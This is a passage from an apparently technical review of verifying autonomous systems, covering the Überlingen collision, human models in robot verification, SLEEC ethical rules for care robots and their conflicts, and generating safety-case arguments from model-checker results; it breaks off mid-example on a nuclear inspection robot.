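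Manufacturers can also change the aircraft so that the assumption holds more often. Airbus, for example, offers a function that helps crews follow advisories correctly by using the autopilot or the flight director, a display that guides manual flying.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was handling the traffic alone, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

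The Tupolev crew had conflicting instructions from two legitimate sources. The ACAS X model does not include an air traffic controller, and its pilot always complies within the permitted delay, so the proof does not cover a crew that follows the controller instead. Lengthening the delay would not help much, since a pilot who never complies has an infinite delay. The engineers would need to model the controller as a separate person who can give instructions without knowing what TCAS has advised.

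*ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published the same month by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a similar case. Two airliners were flying towards each other in cloud at about 7,000 feet. The controller, busy with another conflict, told one to descend when they were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the other to descend.

According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, crews must follow an advisory even when it contradicts the controller, and must tell the controller immediately. This rule gives the engineers better grounds for assuming compliance. But under the same guidance, crews must also follow their own company's procedures, which may differ. Someone who relies on the ACAS X theorem for a particular airline therefore needs to check that airline's manuals and training records as well as the proof.

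### People and robots working together

Researchers can test a model of a person against trials more easily on the ground than in the air. Webster and colleagues (2020), in *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, studied a robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The robot has to determine whether the person is ready to take a part, so that it doesn't drop the part or hold on to it. The researchers used model checking, simulation and experiments with people and the real robot. If the results disagreed, they revised the models or the requirements and tried again.

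Model checking, simulation and experiments with people each make up for a weakness in the others. The model checker covers every case in a simple model, the simulator covers fewer cases in more physical detail, and the experiments include real people but only a few of them. A disagreement between their results can reveal a mistake in the human model that the checker alone would never find. Agreement is weaker evidence, because volunteers who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention to the robot than a worker would at the end of a shift.

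*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* (Lestingi et al., 2020) models people who get tired and whose behaviour is partly random. The model is too complicated to check exhaustively, so the researchers used statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations to estimate the probability that the robot completes its mission. If the probability is too low, the designer can change the plan, for instance by letting a patient rest on the way to an appointment. However, a frail patient may tire much faster than the people who supplied the fatigue data.

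Even crude models can be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study in which a simple simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared in field tests of a robot. Those bugs were faults in the robot, though, and a simulation is much less likely to reveal a surprising human habit, because simulated people do only what the modeller has thought of.

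### A remote operator with too many robots

Some robots and driverless vehicles call a remote operator when they cannot decide what to do. Suppose that the operator responds in time with probability 0.99. If not, the robot attempts a fallback stop, which works with probability 0.9. Harm follows only if both fail, which happens with probability

$$(1 - 0.99) \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of requests. If the operator responds in time with a probability of only 0.80, the figure becomes

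$$(1 - 0.80) \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.02$$

or 2%, which is twenty times as many. Nothing about the robot has changed. To get back to 0.1% by improving the robot alone, the engineers would have to make the fallback stop work 99.5% of the time.

The 0.99 may come from a trial in which the operator had only one robot to respond to. If the same operator handles 20 robots, each of which calls about once an hour for a minute, the operator is busy a third of the time. About a third of requests have to wait, even if the robots call independently. But a power cut or a network fault can make them all call at once. If ten robots call together, the last one waits nine minutes. Its chance of a timely response depends on the other nine, so the engineers can't apply 0.99 to each request separately.

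The event that causes the rush may also make the fallback less reliable. Suppose that 5% of requests come during power cuts, that the operator answers only half of these in time, and that the fallback stop works only 60% of the time in the dark. With the original figures for the other 95%, the probability of harm is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1% of requests. An engineer who looked only at the averages would miss most of this. Overall, the operator fails to respond to 3.45% of requests and the fallback stop fails in 11.5% of conditions, and multiplying the two gives about 0.4%. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and here they tend to happen together.

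A probabilistic model can include a queue of requests and a power cut, but it also needs data on how quickly an overloaded operator responds. A company will have few such measurements unless it stages these events.

### Infusions in intensive care

Written procedures can differ considerably from actual practice, which limits their use as a source for a task model, even though they already list the steps in order. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) shows this difference in a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital, where staff wanted to know how automation might help.

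The team used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which describes work as a network of functions such as ordering a drug or starting a pump. Each function has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. Analysts ask how each function varies in practice and how that variation affects the others. The team's clinicians and safety specialists met roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019, and their network had 38 functions.

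In the ideal sequence, a doctor writes a prescription, a nurse prepares the drug, a second nurse checks it, and the infusion starts. The study found departures at almost every step:

- In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it down later.
- If an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is available, the nurse may continue it in anticipation of an order.
- Nurses sometimes skip the second check, or do it after the infusion has started, because the checker would have to leave another patient.
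- A patient may need 10 to 20 infusions with too few places to connect them, so the nurse decides which drugs go first and may run some faster than normal.

Furniss and colleagues chose not to classify these departures as errors. The departures arise because the ward's rules and goals conflict, and staff have to work around the conflict. For example, a nurse cannot stay with one patient while checking another patient's drugs.

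A formal model based only on the written procedure would leave all this out. Suppose engineers design an automated pump that starts only when a prescription is on the electronic system. In their model, every infusion has a prescription, so the model checker confirms that the pump always starts when a patient needs a drug. It never examines the state in which the doctor has ordered a drug aloud, the patient needs it now and the pump does not start. Habli and colleagues use the infusion study to warn of this kind of disruption.

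The second check causes a less obvious error. If each nurse misses one mistake in ten, two independent checks would miss one in a hundred. But nurses in the study often checked together, which saves time and lets them discuss the patient. If the second nurse just agrees with the first, the pair will still miss one in ten, and a model that assumes independent checks will underestimate the missed mistakes by a factor of ten.

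FRAM does not replace formal verification, since it involves no theorem or exhaustive search. The infusion study also relies on accounts from staff on one ward, and it reports what varies and why, but not how often. Engineers can use it to decide which actions to include in a model, but they would need to count events on the ward to get the probabilities. FRAM models can also be based on direct observation. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes models based on 28 observations of wound care after surgery. The aim was for robotic assistants to fit the work as staff actually do it.

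After adding spoken orders to the model, the engineers still have to decide how the pump should respond to them. For example, it could start on the nurse's instruction and require a prescription within an hour. The engineers can use a model checker to find out whether a patient could then receive the same drug twice, once from the spoken order and again from the written one, but the ward staff have to decide whether an hour without a prescription is acceptable.

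## How are social and legal norms turned into properties a tool can check?

If ward staff decide that a pump can run for an hour on a doctor's spoken order, someone must write that decision as a precise property before a model checker can use it. One notation for this is the SLEEC rule, which can express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu and colleagues describe a five-stage process for such rules, using the ALMI care robot as their example. The development team lists what the robot can do, agrees rules with the people concerned, checks the rules for consistency, builds the robot to follow them, and verifies that it does. Calinescu and colleagues consider it right to cancel the project if a stage still fails after the team has revised the earlier ones.

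### From a principle to a rule

The process starts with the robot's capabilities because they determine which norms matter and which ones the robot can follow. For example, a camera raises privacy questions, and a robot cannot fulfil a duty of care if it cannot contact anyone. The ALMI capability list contains events, which happen at an instant, such as HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport, and measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them, such as humanAssents (whether the person agrees to a call).

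In the elicitation stage, users, lawyers, ethicists, developers and others choose the principles that apply and look for something concrete to stand for each one. For autonomy they might choose asking for assent, which the robot can do through speech recognition. They then write rules of this form:

**when** *event* **and** *condition* **then** *response* **within** *time* **unless** *condition* **then** *other response*

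The "and", "within" and "unless" parts are optional, and a rule can have several "unless" parts. The researchers call these defeaters, but safety engineers use that word for a reason to doubt an argument, so "exception clause" is less confusing. The ALMI example has three rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | If userOccupied, RemindLater |
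| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If not humanAssents, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how easily non-programmers can write such rules. The researchers asked five experts, mostly in law, ethics and psychology, to write rules for a firefighting drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The experts found the language intuitive, but they had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact numbers, and they could not ban an action permanently. Nine of the 17 drone rules relied on abilities that the modelled drone did not have, partly because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine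 new ones.

### What "unless" means

People often read more into the word "unless" than its logical meaning. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Logically, this means that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. Listeners tend to infer that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but she might join remotely. Likewise, a rule that the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed does not forbid it to open them when the user is undressed. If the curtains should stay closed in that case, the rule's writer has to add that response to the exception clause.

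With that settled, the researchers translate each rule into ordinary logic. A rule with trigger C₀, response O₀ and two exception clauses becomes

$$(C_0 \land \neg C_1 \to O_0) \land (C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 \to O_1) \land (C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 \to O_2)$$

They also prove that deciding whether a given obligation follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete. A single situation in which every rule holds and the obligation doesn't is enough to show that it doesn't follow, but showing that it does means ruling out every such situation, and no known method always does this quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million combinations. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every condition is the negation of a basic fact and every response is a plain positive obligation, but the ALMI rules as written don't have this form. These worst cases may matter little for a care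 robot, since Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical system to have tens of rules, not hundreds. A more serious limitation is that this translation leaves out time limits, which R2 and R3 depend on.

### The smoke alarm and the refusal

Getir Yaman and colleagues include time by translating each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side. An event called "tock" marks one unit of time. R2 becomes a process that waits for the smoke alarm and then requires a call within two minutes. R3 becomes a process that allows no call for four minutes if the person on the floor does not assent. The tool runs two such processes together, with the same values for all the measures, and lets a shared event happen only when both allow it. The rules conflict if the model checker, FDR, can reach a state where nothing more can happen or only time can pass.

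Suppose that the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and that the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, but R3 forbids one until minute 4. At minute 3 the two processes are stuck, because time cannot pass without a call and the call cannot happen. In general, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the rules conflict when

$$a + 2 < 4$$

that is, when it sounds less than two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues write in their text that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes, and they give the length of the ban as three minutes, although the rule they print has four. With the printed rule, an alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict, because the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5. With a three-minute ban, the conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded within one minute.

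*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one rule requires a message to a caregiver and another blocks it. It presents the conflict as a trade-off between avoiding harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. Many conflicts have more ordinary causes. The pairwise check found eight conflicts and 22 redundancies in the 17 drone rules, and three conflicts and six redundancies in 21 rules for the dressing robot. The experts confirmed that all of them were genuine, but the dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability.

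### Checking all the rules together

Some faults do not show up as a conflict between two rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the whole ruleset into first-order logic, which can express statements about all events and all times. A solver then searches for a history, meaning a timed list of events and measurements, that obeys every rule. If *L(Rules)* is the set of all such histories, then

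$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(\text{desired}) = \emptyset$$

means that the rules are too restrictive, because no history both obeys them and contains the desired behaviour. If instead

$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(\text{concern}) \neq \emptyset$$

the rules are insufficient, because the robot can obey all of them and still do something that people wanted to prevent. The solver also looks for situations in which no rule has yet been broken but every possible continuation will break one.

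In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot can follow both rules, but it must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for the half hour the team wanted.

The same kind of check reveals the worst fault in R3. The team wants the robot to call for help when a person is lying unresponsive on the floor. An unresponsive person cannot assent, so the exception clause applies and forbids the call. Strictly, this ban ends after four minutes, although Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for such a person. After four minutes the robot may call, but no rule requires it to, so it could leave an unconscious person on the floor indefinitely without breaking R3.

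R1 has a smaller gap of the same kind. If the user is busy when the mealtime signal comes, the robot has to issue RemindLater, but no rule requires a later reminder. For a user with memory problems, that could mean a missed lunch. The solver would find this gap if somebody wrote "the user is never told about the meal" as a concern, but it cannot generate the concern itself. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, quoting Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and say it is difficult to determine when a ruleset is sufficient.

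Feng and colleagues applied their method to nine case studies with 233 rules and report 62 issues. Lawyers or carers can help fix such issues only if they understand the tool's output. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that non-technical users find a model checker's counterexamples hard to interpret, and uses a language model to explain them. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) took the simpler approach of removing irrelevant details. Their earlier tool showed 15 measurements with the ALMI conflict, and the new version shows only the three that participants needed. A doctor, a psychologist, a philosopher and a software engineer all worked faster with the new version, but the trial included only these four people, and the new version also has autocomplete, which may explain some of the gain.

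### Does the repair work?

Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called userResponsive to R3, so that the ban applies only if the person responds and does not assent. They also cut the ban to one minute. In all other cases, the revised rule, R3′, still requires the robot to call within four minutes of a fall.

The new measure solves the problem of the unconscious person if the robot can tell who is responsive. The researchers suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to check for a response. If it misses a quiet "no", it calls for help that the person did not want. If it mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, an unconscious person faces the same problem that the measure was meant to solve. The rule allows only yes or no for userResponsive, so the safety argument has to account for the chance of such mistakes separately.

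The shorter ban removes every conflict in which the fall comes before the alarm, but some remain when the alarm comes first. Under R2, the robot has two minutes to report a fire, so the user may fall after the alarm sounds but before the robot calls. If the fall comes more than a minute after the alarm, even a one-minute ban ends after R2's deadline. The table counts minutes from the first event and assumes that the user is responsive and refuses help.

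| Events | Call due by | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, then alarm 1 minute later | 3 | Banned until 4: conflict | Banned until 1: no conflict |
| Fall, then alarm 3 minutes later | 5 | Banned until 4: no conflict | Banned until 1: no conflict |
| Alarm, then fall 0.5 minutes later | 2 | Banned until 4.5: conflict | Banned until 1.5: no conflict |
| Alarm, then fall 1.5 minutes later | 2 | Banned until 5.5: conflict | Banned until 2.5: conflict |

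In the last row, R2 and R3′ still conflict. FDR found the same kind of conflict between two of the drone rules. One required the drone to fly home within a minute of a low-battery warning, and the other forbade it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. When the alarm sounded 13 seconds after the warning, the one-minute deadline came 47 seconds later, while the drone was still forbidden to fly home.

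A robot that reports every fire at once would avoid the remaining conflict, but R2 does not require that. The team could instead give fire priority over a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues do this in the implementation stage, where they describe a guardrail that checks the robot's actions in software. It blocks calls without assent unless something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. Such a guardrail would resolve every conflict in the table, however long the ban. But R3′ as printed omits this priority, so a robot that followed the guardrail could break the rule the engineers verify it against.

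An exception clause is not enough to write the priority into R3′, because the robot evaluates the clause only once, when the rule triggers. A clause about smoke would work if the alarm had already sounded when the user fell, but it would not end a ban already running when the alarm sounded. The team would therefore also need a ban shorter than two minutes, or a way for an event to cancel a ban.

### Who should choose the length of the ban?

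Any ban shorter than two minutes removes the conflict that Calinescu and colleagues wanted to fix. A consistency check cannot show that one minute is better than a minute and a half, or that shortening the ban is better than giving fire priority. The choice affects people who fall when there is no fire, presumably the usual case. R3 required the robot to respect a conscious person's refusal for four minutes, whereas R3′ lets it call after 61 seconds. Neither rule requires the robot to ask again before calling.

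A short ban has other justifications besides consistency. A person who has just fallen may refuse help from embarrassment or confusion. Because the robot checks humanAssents only once, a woman who says no and then finds that she can't get up may have to wait for the ban to end, even if she asks for help. A longer ban also has a justification, since she may know from experience that she needs three minutes to stand. If an ambulance arrives each time, she may start switching the robot off, and then it can't help her when she is unconscious.

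Engineers can explain these consequences, but users and their carers should set the default because they will live with the results. A clinician should advise them on how quickly a fall leads to harm, and a lawyer on the right to refuse help. Each user should then be able to choose a longer or shorter period, within limits that keep the rules consistent. Stakeholders may still disagree, and Calinescu and colleagues accept that people can interpret the same value differently and may never reach consensus. They call for better methods of deliberation, with criteria for when to stop.

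In Goal Structuring Notation, the safety case should have separate goals for "the rules are consistent" and "a one-minute ban is acceptable". The tool's output supports the first, and a record of the consultation supports the second. A context node should give the exact version of the rules. A justification should state why the group chose one minute, which alternatives it rejected, who took part, and who disagreed. Otherwise a later reader could mistake the tool's result for approval of the ban. An ethics assurance argument would also have to guard against this mistake.

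### Building and verifying the robot

In the implementation stage, engineers connect each event and measure in the rules to something in the robot. HumanOnFloor might come from the fall detector, and humanAssents from a short conversation. They also label training examples, such as falls with and without assent, to show which responses comply with the rules. A person's consent may last for days or weeks, while the robot processes its sensor data many times a second, so engineers have to decide how often the robot should ask for consent.

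For verification, the engineers model the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the model into tock-CSP. The model complies with a rule if every history it can produce, reduced to the events in that rule, is one that the rule allows. The faulty ALMI design, which let the robot finish its current task first, produced this counterexample to R3:

| Minute | What happens |
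|---|---|
| 0 | The mealtime signal comes. The user is not occupied, and the robot informs them. |
| 1 | The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. |
| 4 | The robot abandons the errand. |
| 6 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support. |

The design would fail R3′ as well, since the four-minute limit for a person who assents is the same.

A design can also fail because its other requirements clash with the rules. The dressing robot satisfied four of the five rules that Getir Yaman and colleagues checked. Under the remaining rule, a user who abandons dressing has two minutes to agree to another attempt, and the robot may not call support during that time. The designers had also required the robot to call support within a minute of a fall if the user agreed. If the user fell and then abandoned dressing, the robot could not meet both requirements. A domain expert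 judged the one-minute limit too strict, so the remedy was to relax it. This made the model consistent but allowed a slower response to a fall, which would have to be justified in a safety case.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also check the rules while the system is running. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program, an enforcer, for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcer collects information from the robot's sensors, works out which of nine rules apply, and sends the robot the required action, which overrides whatever the robot had planned.

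In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the enforcer always selected the expected action, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. In tests on artificial rulesets with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For a ruleset of realistic size, the delay hardly matters when a robot is reminding somebody to eat.

The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they did not measure how well a robot recognises a tired or injured patient. The researchers also ran one of the rules on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet support time limits, which R2 and R3 would need. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules, and the researchers do not report asking any patients or nurses. The four disagreed about whether a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent protects autonomy or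 just reflects the law.

The expected actions came from the same interpretation of the rules as the enforcer itself, so the tests could not show whether that interpretation was a good one. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

- Normally, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do.
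- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues follow the logic of Troquard and colleagues, in which an exception clause counts only if all the earlier ones apply too. Suppose a patient completes every repetition but strains a shoulder. The clause about too few repetitions does not apply, so the robot ignores the later clause about physical problems and shows the next exercise. In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last clause whose condition is true decides, so the robot would alert a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order of the clauses to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems. But a carer who approved the rule in plain English could have expected either behaviour, so the safety case has to state which interpretation the tools use.

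Calinescu and colleagues list preferences that nobody knows before deployment among the open problems. For example, one patient may want encouragement while another prefers to exercise in silence. An enforcer helps because staff can load new rules without rewriting the robot's software. However, every change can introduce a new conflict, so somebody has to repeat the consistency checks before the new rules take effect.

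### Traffic law

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers and courts, so it contains many terms that no sensor can measure. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" in the conditions. German law normally requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi and colleagues (2017) first wrote traffic rules in logic, with vague terms such as "safe distance" as placeholders. They then defined these terms using positions, speeds and accelerations, and used the proof assistant Isabelle to generate a program that checks whether a vehicle complied.

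A simple version of the German rule shows what such a definition has to add. Suppose that two cars are travelling at the same speed *v*. The car behind reacts after a time *t* and brakes at *b*, while the car ahead brakes at *c*, and *b* is no greater than *c*. The car behind can stop in time if the gap is more than

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2c}$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and both cars braking at 8 m/s², the gap has to be more than 30 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap has to be more than about 49 metres. The law does not specify how hard either car brakes, so its wording is compatible with both figures. The engineers have to supply the braking rates, and the proof depends on them.

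"Reasonable" is harder, because the law gives no single test for it. Engineers can choose a stricter condition they can measure, such as a speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see. Like assent used as a stand-in for autonomy, this condition can be met while the norm is violated. A court might still find the speed unreasonable if children were playing beside the road, even though the car could have stopped for anything already in its path. The proof shows only that the car meets the engineers' condition. The safety case also needs a legal argument that meeting it is enough on the roads where the car will drive, and lawyers must review that argument as courts decide new cases.

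## How is a verification result turned into part of a safety argument?

A model checker prints a short report with the name of the property, the number of states it examined and the word "true" or "false". In a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), that report becomes a solution node. Engineers have usually run the checker and typed the report's name into the node by hand. Yan and colleagues point out that the checking then happens outside the argument. If the software changes and nobody repeats the check, the node still cites a result about the old version.

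Several groups have therefore built tools that generate the node, and sometimes the argument above it, from the verification. This keeps the argument consistent with the verification and saves some typing. But someone still has to link the formal result to a claim in English, and a mistake in that link is easy to miss when a program has drawn the diagram.

### Arguments derived from proofs

Some of the first work of this kind dealt with automatically generated code. Engineers often design a control system as a diagram, and a code generator then writes the program. In 2008 and 2009, Nurlida Basir, Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer studied how to argue that such programs are safe. Their verifier adds statements to the code about what must be true at each point, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove them. If the prover succeeds, the reviewer receives many machine-written proofs that few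 people can read, and the assumptions are hard to find in them.

The three researchers used the same information to write a safety argument. Its upper part is generic and explains what the safety property means, while its lower part follows the verifier's path through the particular program. They later converted the proofs into arguments too, dropping the steps that were only logical bookkeeping and replacing each of the others with a small piece of argument.

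Suppose the generated code divides a distance by a speed. To show that it never divides by zero, the prover needs the speed to be above zero at that line. If an earlier line tests for this, the argument includes it as a goal supported by the code. If the speed comes directly from a sensor, the prover can finish only if someone has supplied the assumption that the sensor never reads zero, and the argument shows that assumption. A hardware engineer who can't read the proof can read the assumption, and will know it is false because the sensor reads zero whenever the vehicle is stationary. The main benefit of redrawing a proof as an argument is to make such assumptions visible, since redrawing doesn't change whether the theorem is true.

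Denney and Ganesh Pai then placed proofs of this kind in the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. People wrote the upper part of the argument from a hazard analysis and used AdvoCATE, NASA's Assurance Case Automation Toolset, for the lower part. According to Yan and colleagues, AdvoCATE runs AutoCert, a program that checks generated code against formal properties and produces machine-checkable certificates. A reader can follow the argument from a hazard down to the flight software.

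AdvoCATE also has a pattern for making an informal claim formal, in which the user types a formula into a slot. The user can state any property that the chosen logic can express, but needs to know the logic well. The pattern doesn't restrict the formula's structure, so the user can enter a formula that means something different from the informal claim.

### Arguments inside a theorem prover

Simon Foster and colleagues at York developed Isabelle/SACM, in which the whole argument is a document inside the proof assistant Isabelle. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard format for storing assurance cases. An engineer can write a claim in English, logic or a mixture of the two, and attach a theorem to it by name. Isabelle checks that every item the argument cites exists and is of the right kind, and that the attached proofs still work. If an engineer changes the model of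 a robot and its proof of deadlock freedom then fails, Isabelle reports an error in the safety case as well.

In 2015 Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, asked whether formal assurance arguments were a solution in search of a problem. Graydon saw no clear evidence that formalising an argument improves it, or that any improvement would be worth the cost, although computer scientists tend to associate formality with rigour. Formalising an argument might also do harm, because it limits the readership to people who know formal logic. A plant operator, for example, would probably miss a false statement written in symbols that they would have spotted in English.

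Isabelle/SACM answers part of this objection because claims can stay in English while the machine checks the links and the proofs. The computer scientist John Rushby argues more generally that if every step of an argument is strictly logical, all the doubt must lie in the premises, so reviewers know where to look for it. Neither reply provides the evidence Graydon asked for, which would have to come from experiments on whether reviewers find more mistakes. Also, a claim such as "The recovery crew can reach the robot within an hour" passes every logical check even if the site has no recovery crew.

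### From a requirement to an evidence node

Yan and colleagues concentrate on the bottom of the argument, where a claim about one software requirement meets its evidence. Their running example is a robot that wanders about testing the air for dangerous gases. When it finds one, it drops a flag and stops. The first requirement is that the robot shall drop the flag if it detects a dangerous gas, and it becomes evidence in four steps:

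| Step | Who or what does it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure the requirement | An engineer, with a template | "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen" |
| 2. Generate the assertion | A program | After a stop signal, the model may produce only the flag or another stop signal |
| 3. Check it | The model checker FDR | True or false |
| 4. Integrate the evidence | A program | A node with the result, under the claim about this requirement |

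One of the two decisions the engineer makes in the first step is which events in the model represent the words of the requirement. Here, "a dangerous gas is detected" is represented by a stop signal from the gas-analysis software to the movement software. If dirt blocks the gas sensor, the software never sends that signal, so the robot can drive through the gas without violating the assertion.

The engineer also chooses one of nine templates, and this choice determines the checker. FDR handles the order and timing of events. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, handles probabilities and averages. Isabelle handles deadlock freedom when the model contains real numbers. The engineer does not need to know these tools' input languages, but must know the robot's model well enough to name its events correctly.

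If the result is "false", the program also records that in the argument, and the engineer has to open the checker to find out why. After a change to the model, the whole process can run again and replace the old evidence. Yan and colleagues expect an engineer to review the argument before it goes to a certification authority.

They tried the method on four robots. The times in the table are for generating the assertions and inserting the evidence, on a laptop-class processor.

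| Robot | Checker | Properties | Automated processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | PRISM | 3 | 0.10 s |
| Industrial painting robot | FDR | 4 | 0.36 s |
| Underwater vehicle | Isabelle | 1 | 0.67 s |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | FDR | 4 | 0.18 s |

Even the slowest took less than 0.7 seconds. The checkers take longer. For one property of the mail robot, PRISM needed about 40 seconds for each of eight offices, or more than five minutes in all. The slowest part is the human work of structuring the requirements, which took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. The researchers estimate that an engineer without the tool would spend 3 to 10 minutes writing each assertion and another one or two updating the argument. On those figures, the tool saves little time on the first pass but more when the model changes, because the engineers can reuse the same requirements.

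### Complete diagrams and weak requirements

Yan and colleagues guarantee that their arguments are structurally complete, meaning that every requirement someone has linked to a claim has a result attached. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the requirements are the right ones. In their mail robot example, the top claim is that the robot delivers the mail to its destination, and three software requirements support it.

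The first property is that the robot's probability of running out of power at each office is below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices. But a robot would also pass this check if it were certain to run out of power somewhere, with a one-in-eight chance at each office.

The second requirement is that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before its battery runs out. According to the paper, the battery starts with 20 units and each move uses one. The battery therefore can't run out before the twentieth move, so the requirement can't fail.

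The third is that there is at least one path on which the robot does not get stuck. This can be true even if the robot gets stuck on every other path.

These three requirements are meant to demonstrate the tool, not to certify a robot. None of them covers the people in the offices, who might leave a chair in the corridor or need a document by noon. But a diagram built on such weak requirements looks as complete as one built on strong ones.

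A template can also guarantee less than its wording suggests. In the gas example, the template's wording is "shall also be seen", but FDR compares only sequences of events, and a sequence that ends early still passes the check. The check therefore establishes that nothing else happens between the stop signal and the flag, but not that the robot ever drops the flag.

This matters more for the painting robot, which uses high voltage to charge paint particles and could start a fire if it sparked. One of its requirements is that the controller sets the voltage to zero when the 24-volt power supply goes off. If the controller registered the loss of power and then froze with the high voltage still on, it would have produced no forbidden sequence, so the generated assertion would still be true. A check for deadlock would catch the fault, but the painting robot's four requirements don't include one.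 The deadline template would also catch it, because it treats each tick of the clock as an event, and a controller that lets too many ticks pass without responding breaks the rule.

Yan and colleagues tested their generator by comparing its assertions with ones that experts had written by hand in earlier work. The checkers gave the same verdicts on both. This is good evidence that the generator fills in the templates correctly, but weaker evidence about the templates themselves, because the experts may have made the same choices.

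### The nuclear inspection robot

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) generate a larger part of the argument. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. A software component called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. When radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches the robot from Patrol to Caution mode, which slows it down. Above a second threshold, the wrapper switches it to Emergency Retrieval mode, in which the robot stops and stays where it is.

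The researchers modelled the robot twice. They used RoboChart and FDR to check the logic of the controllers, and PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol or enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, their tool, PRISM2GSN, runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new argument in AdvoCATE's format. The top goal is that the model satisfies all the properties. A strategy divides this into one goal for each property, with the formula as its context and PRISM's result as its solution. Engineers have to link the RoboChart results by hand, and they also manually add labels that should help them update the argument in service.

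The tool prevents outdated results for the PRISM properties, because nobody can save a new formula without running the check. The argument's correctness depends on whether each formula expresses the claim in its goal.

### A formula and its English description

The paper prints each formula beside a description in English. One description is a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the transition into Emergency Retrieval mode. The formula beside it is

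$$P_{\geq 1}\,[\,F\,(rad = 2 \land sw = 2)\,]$$

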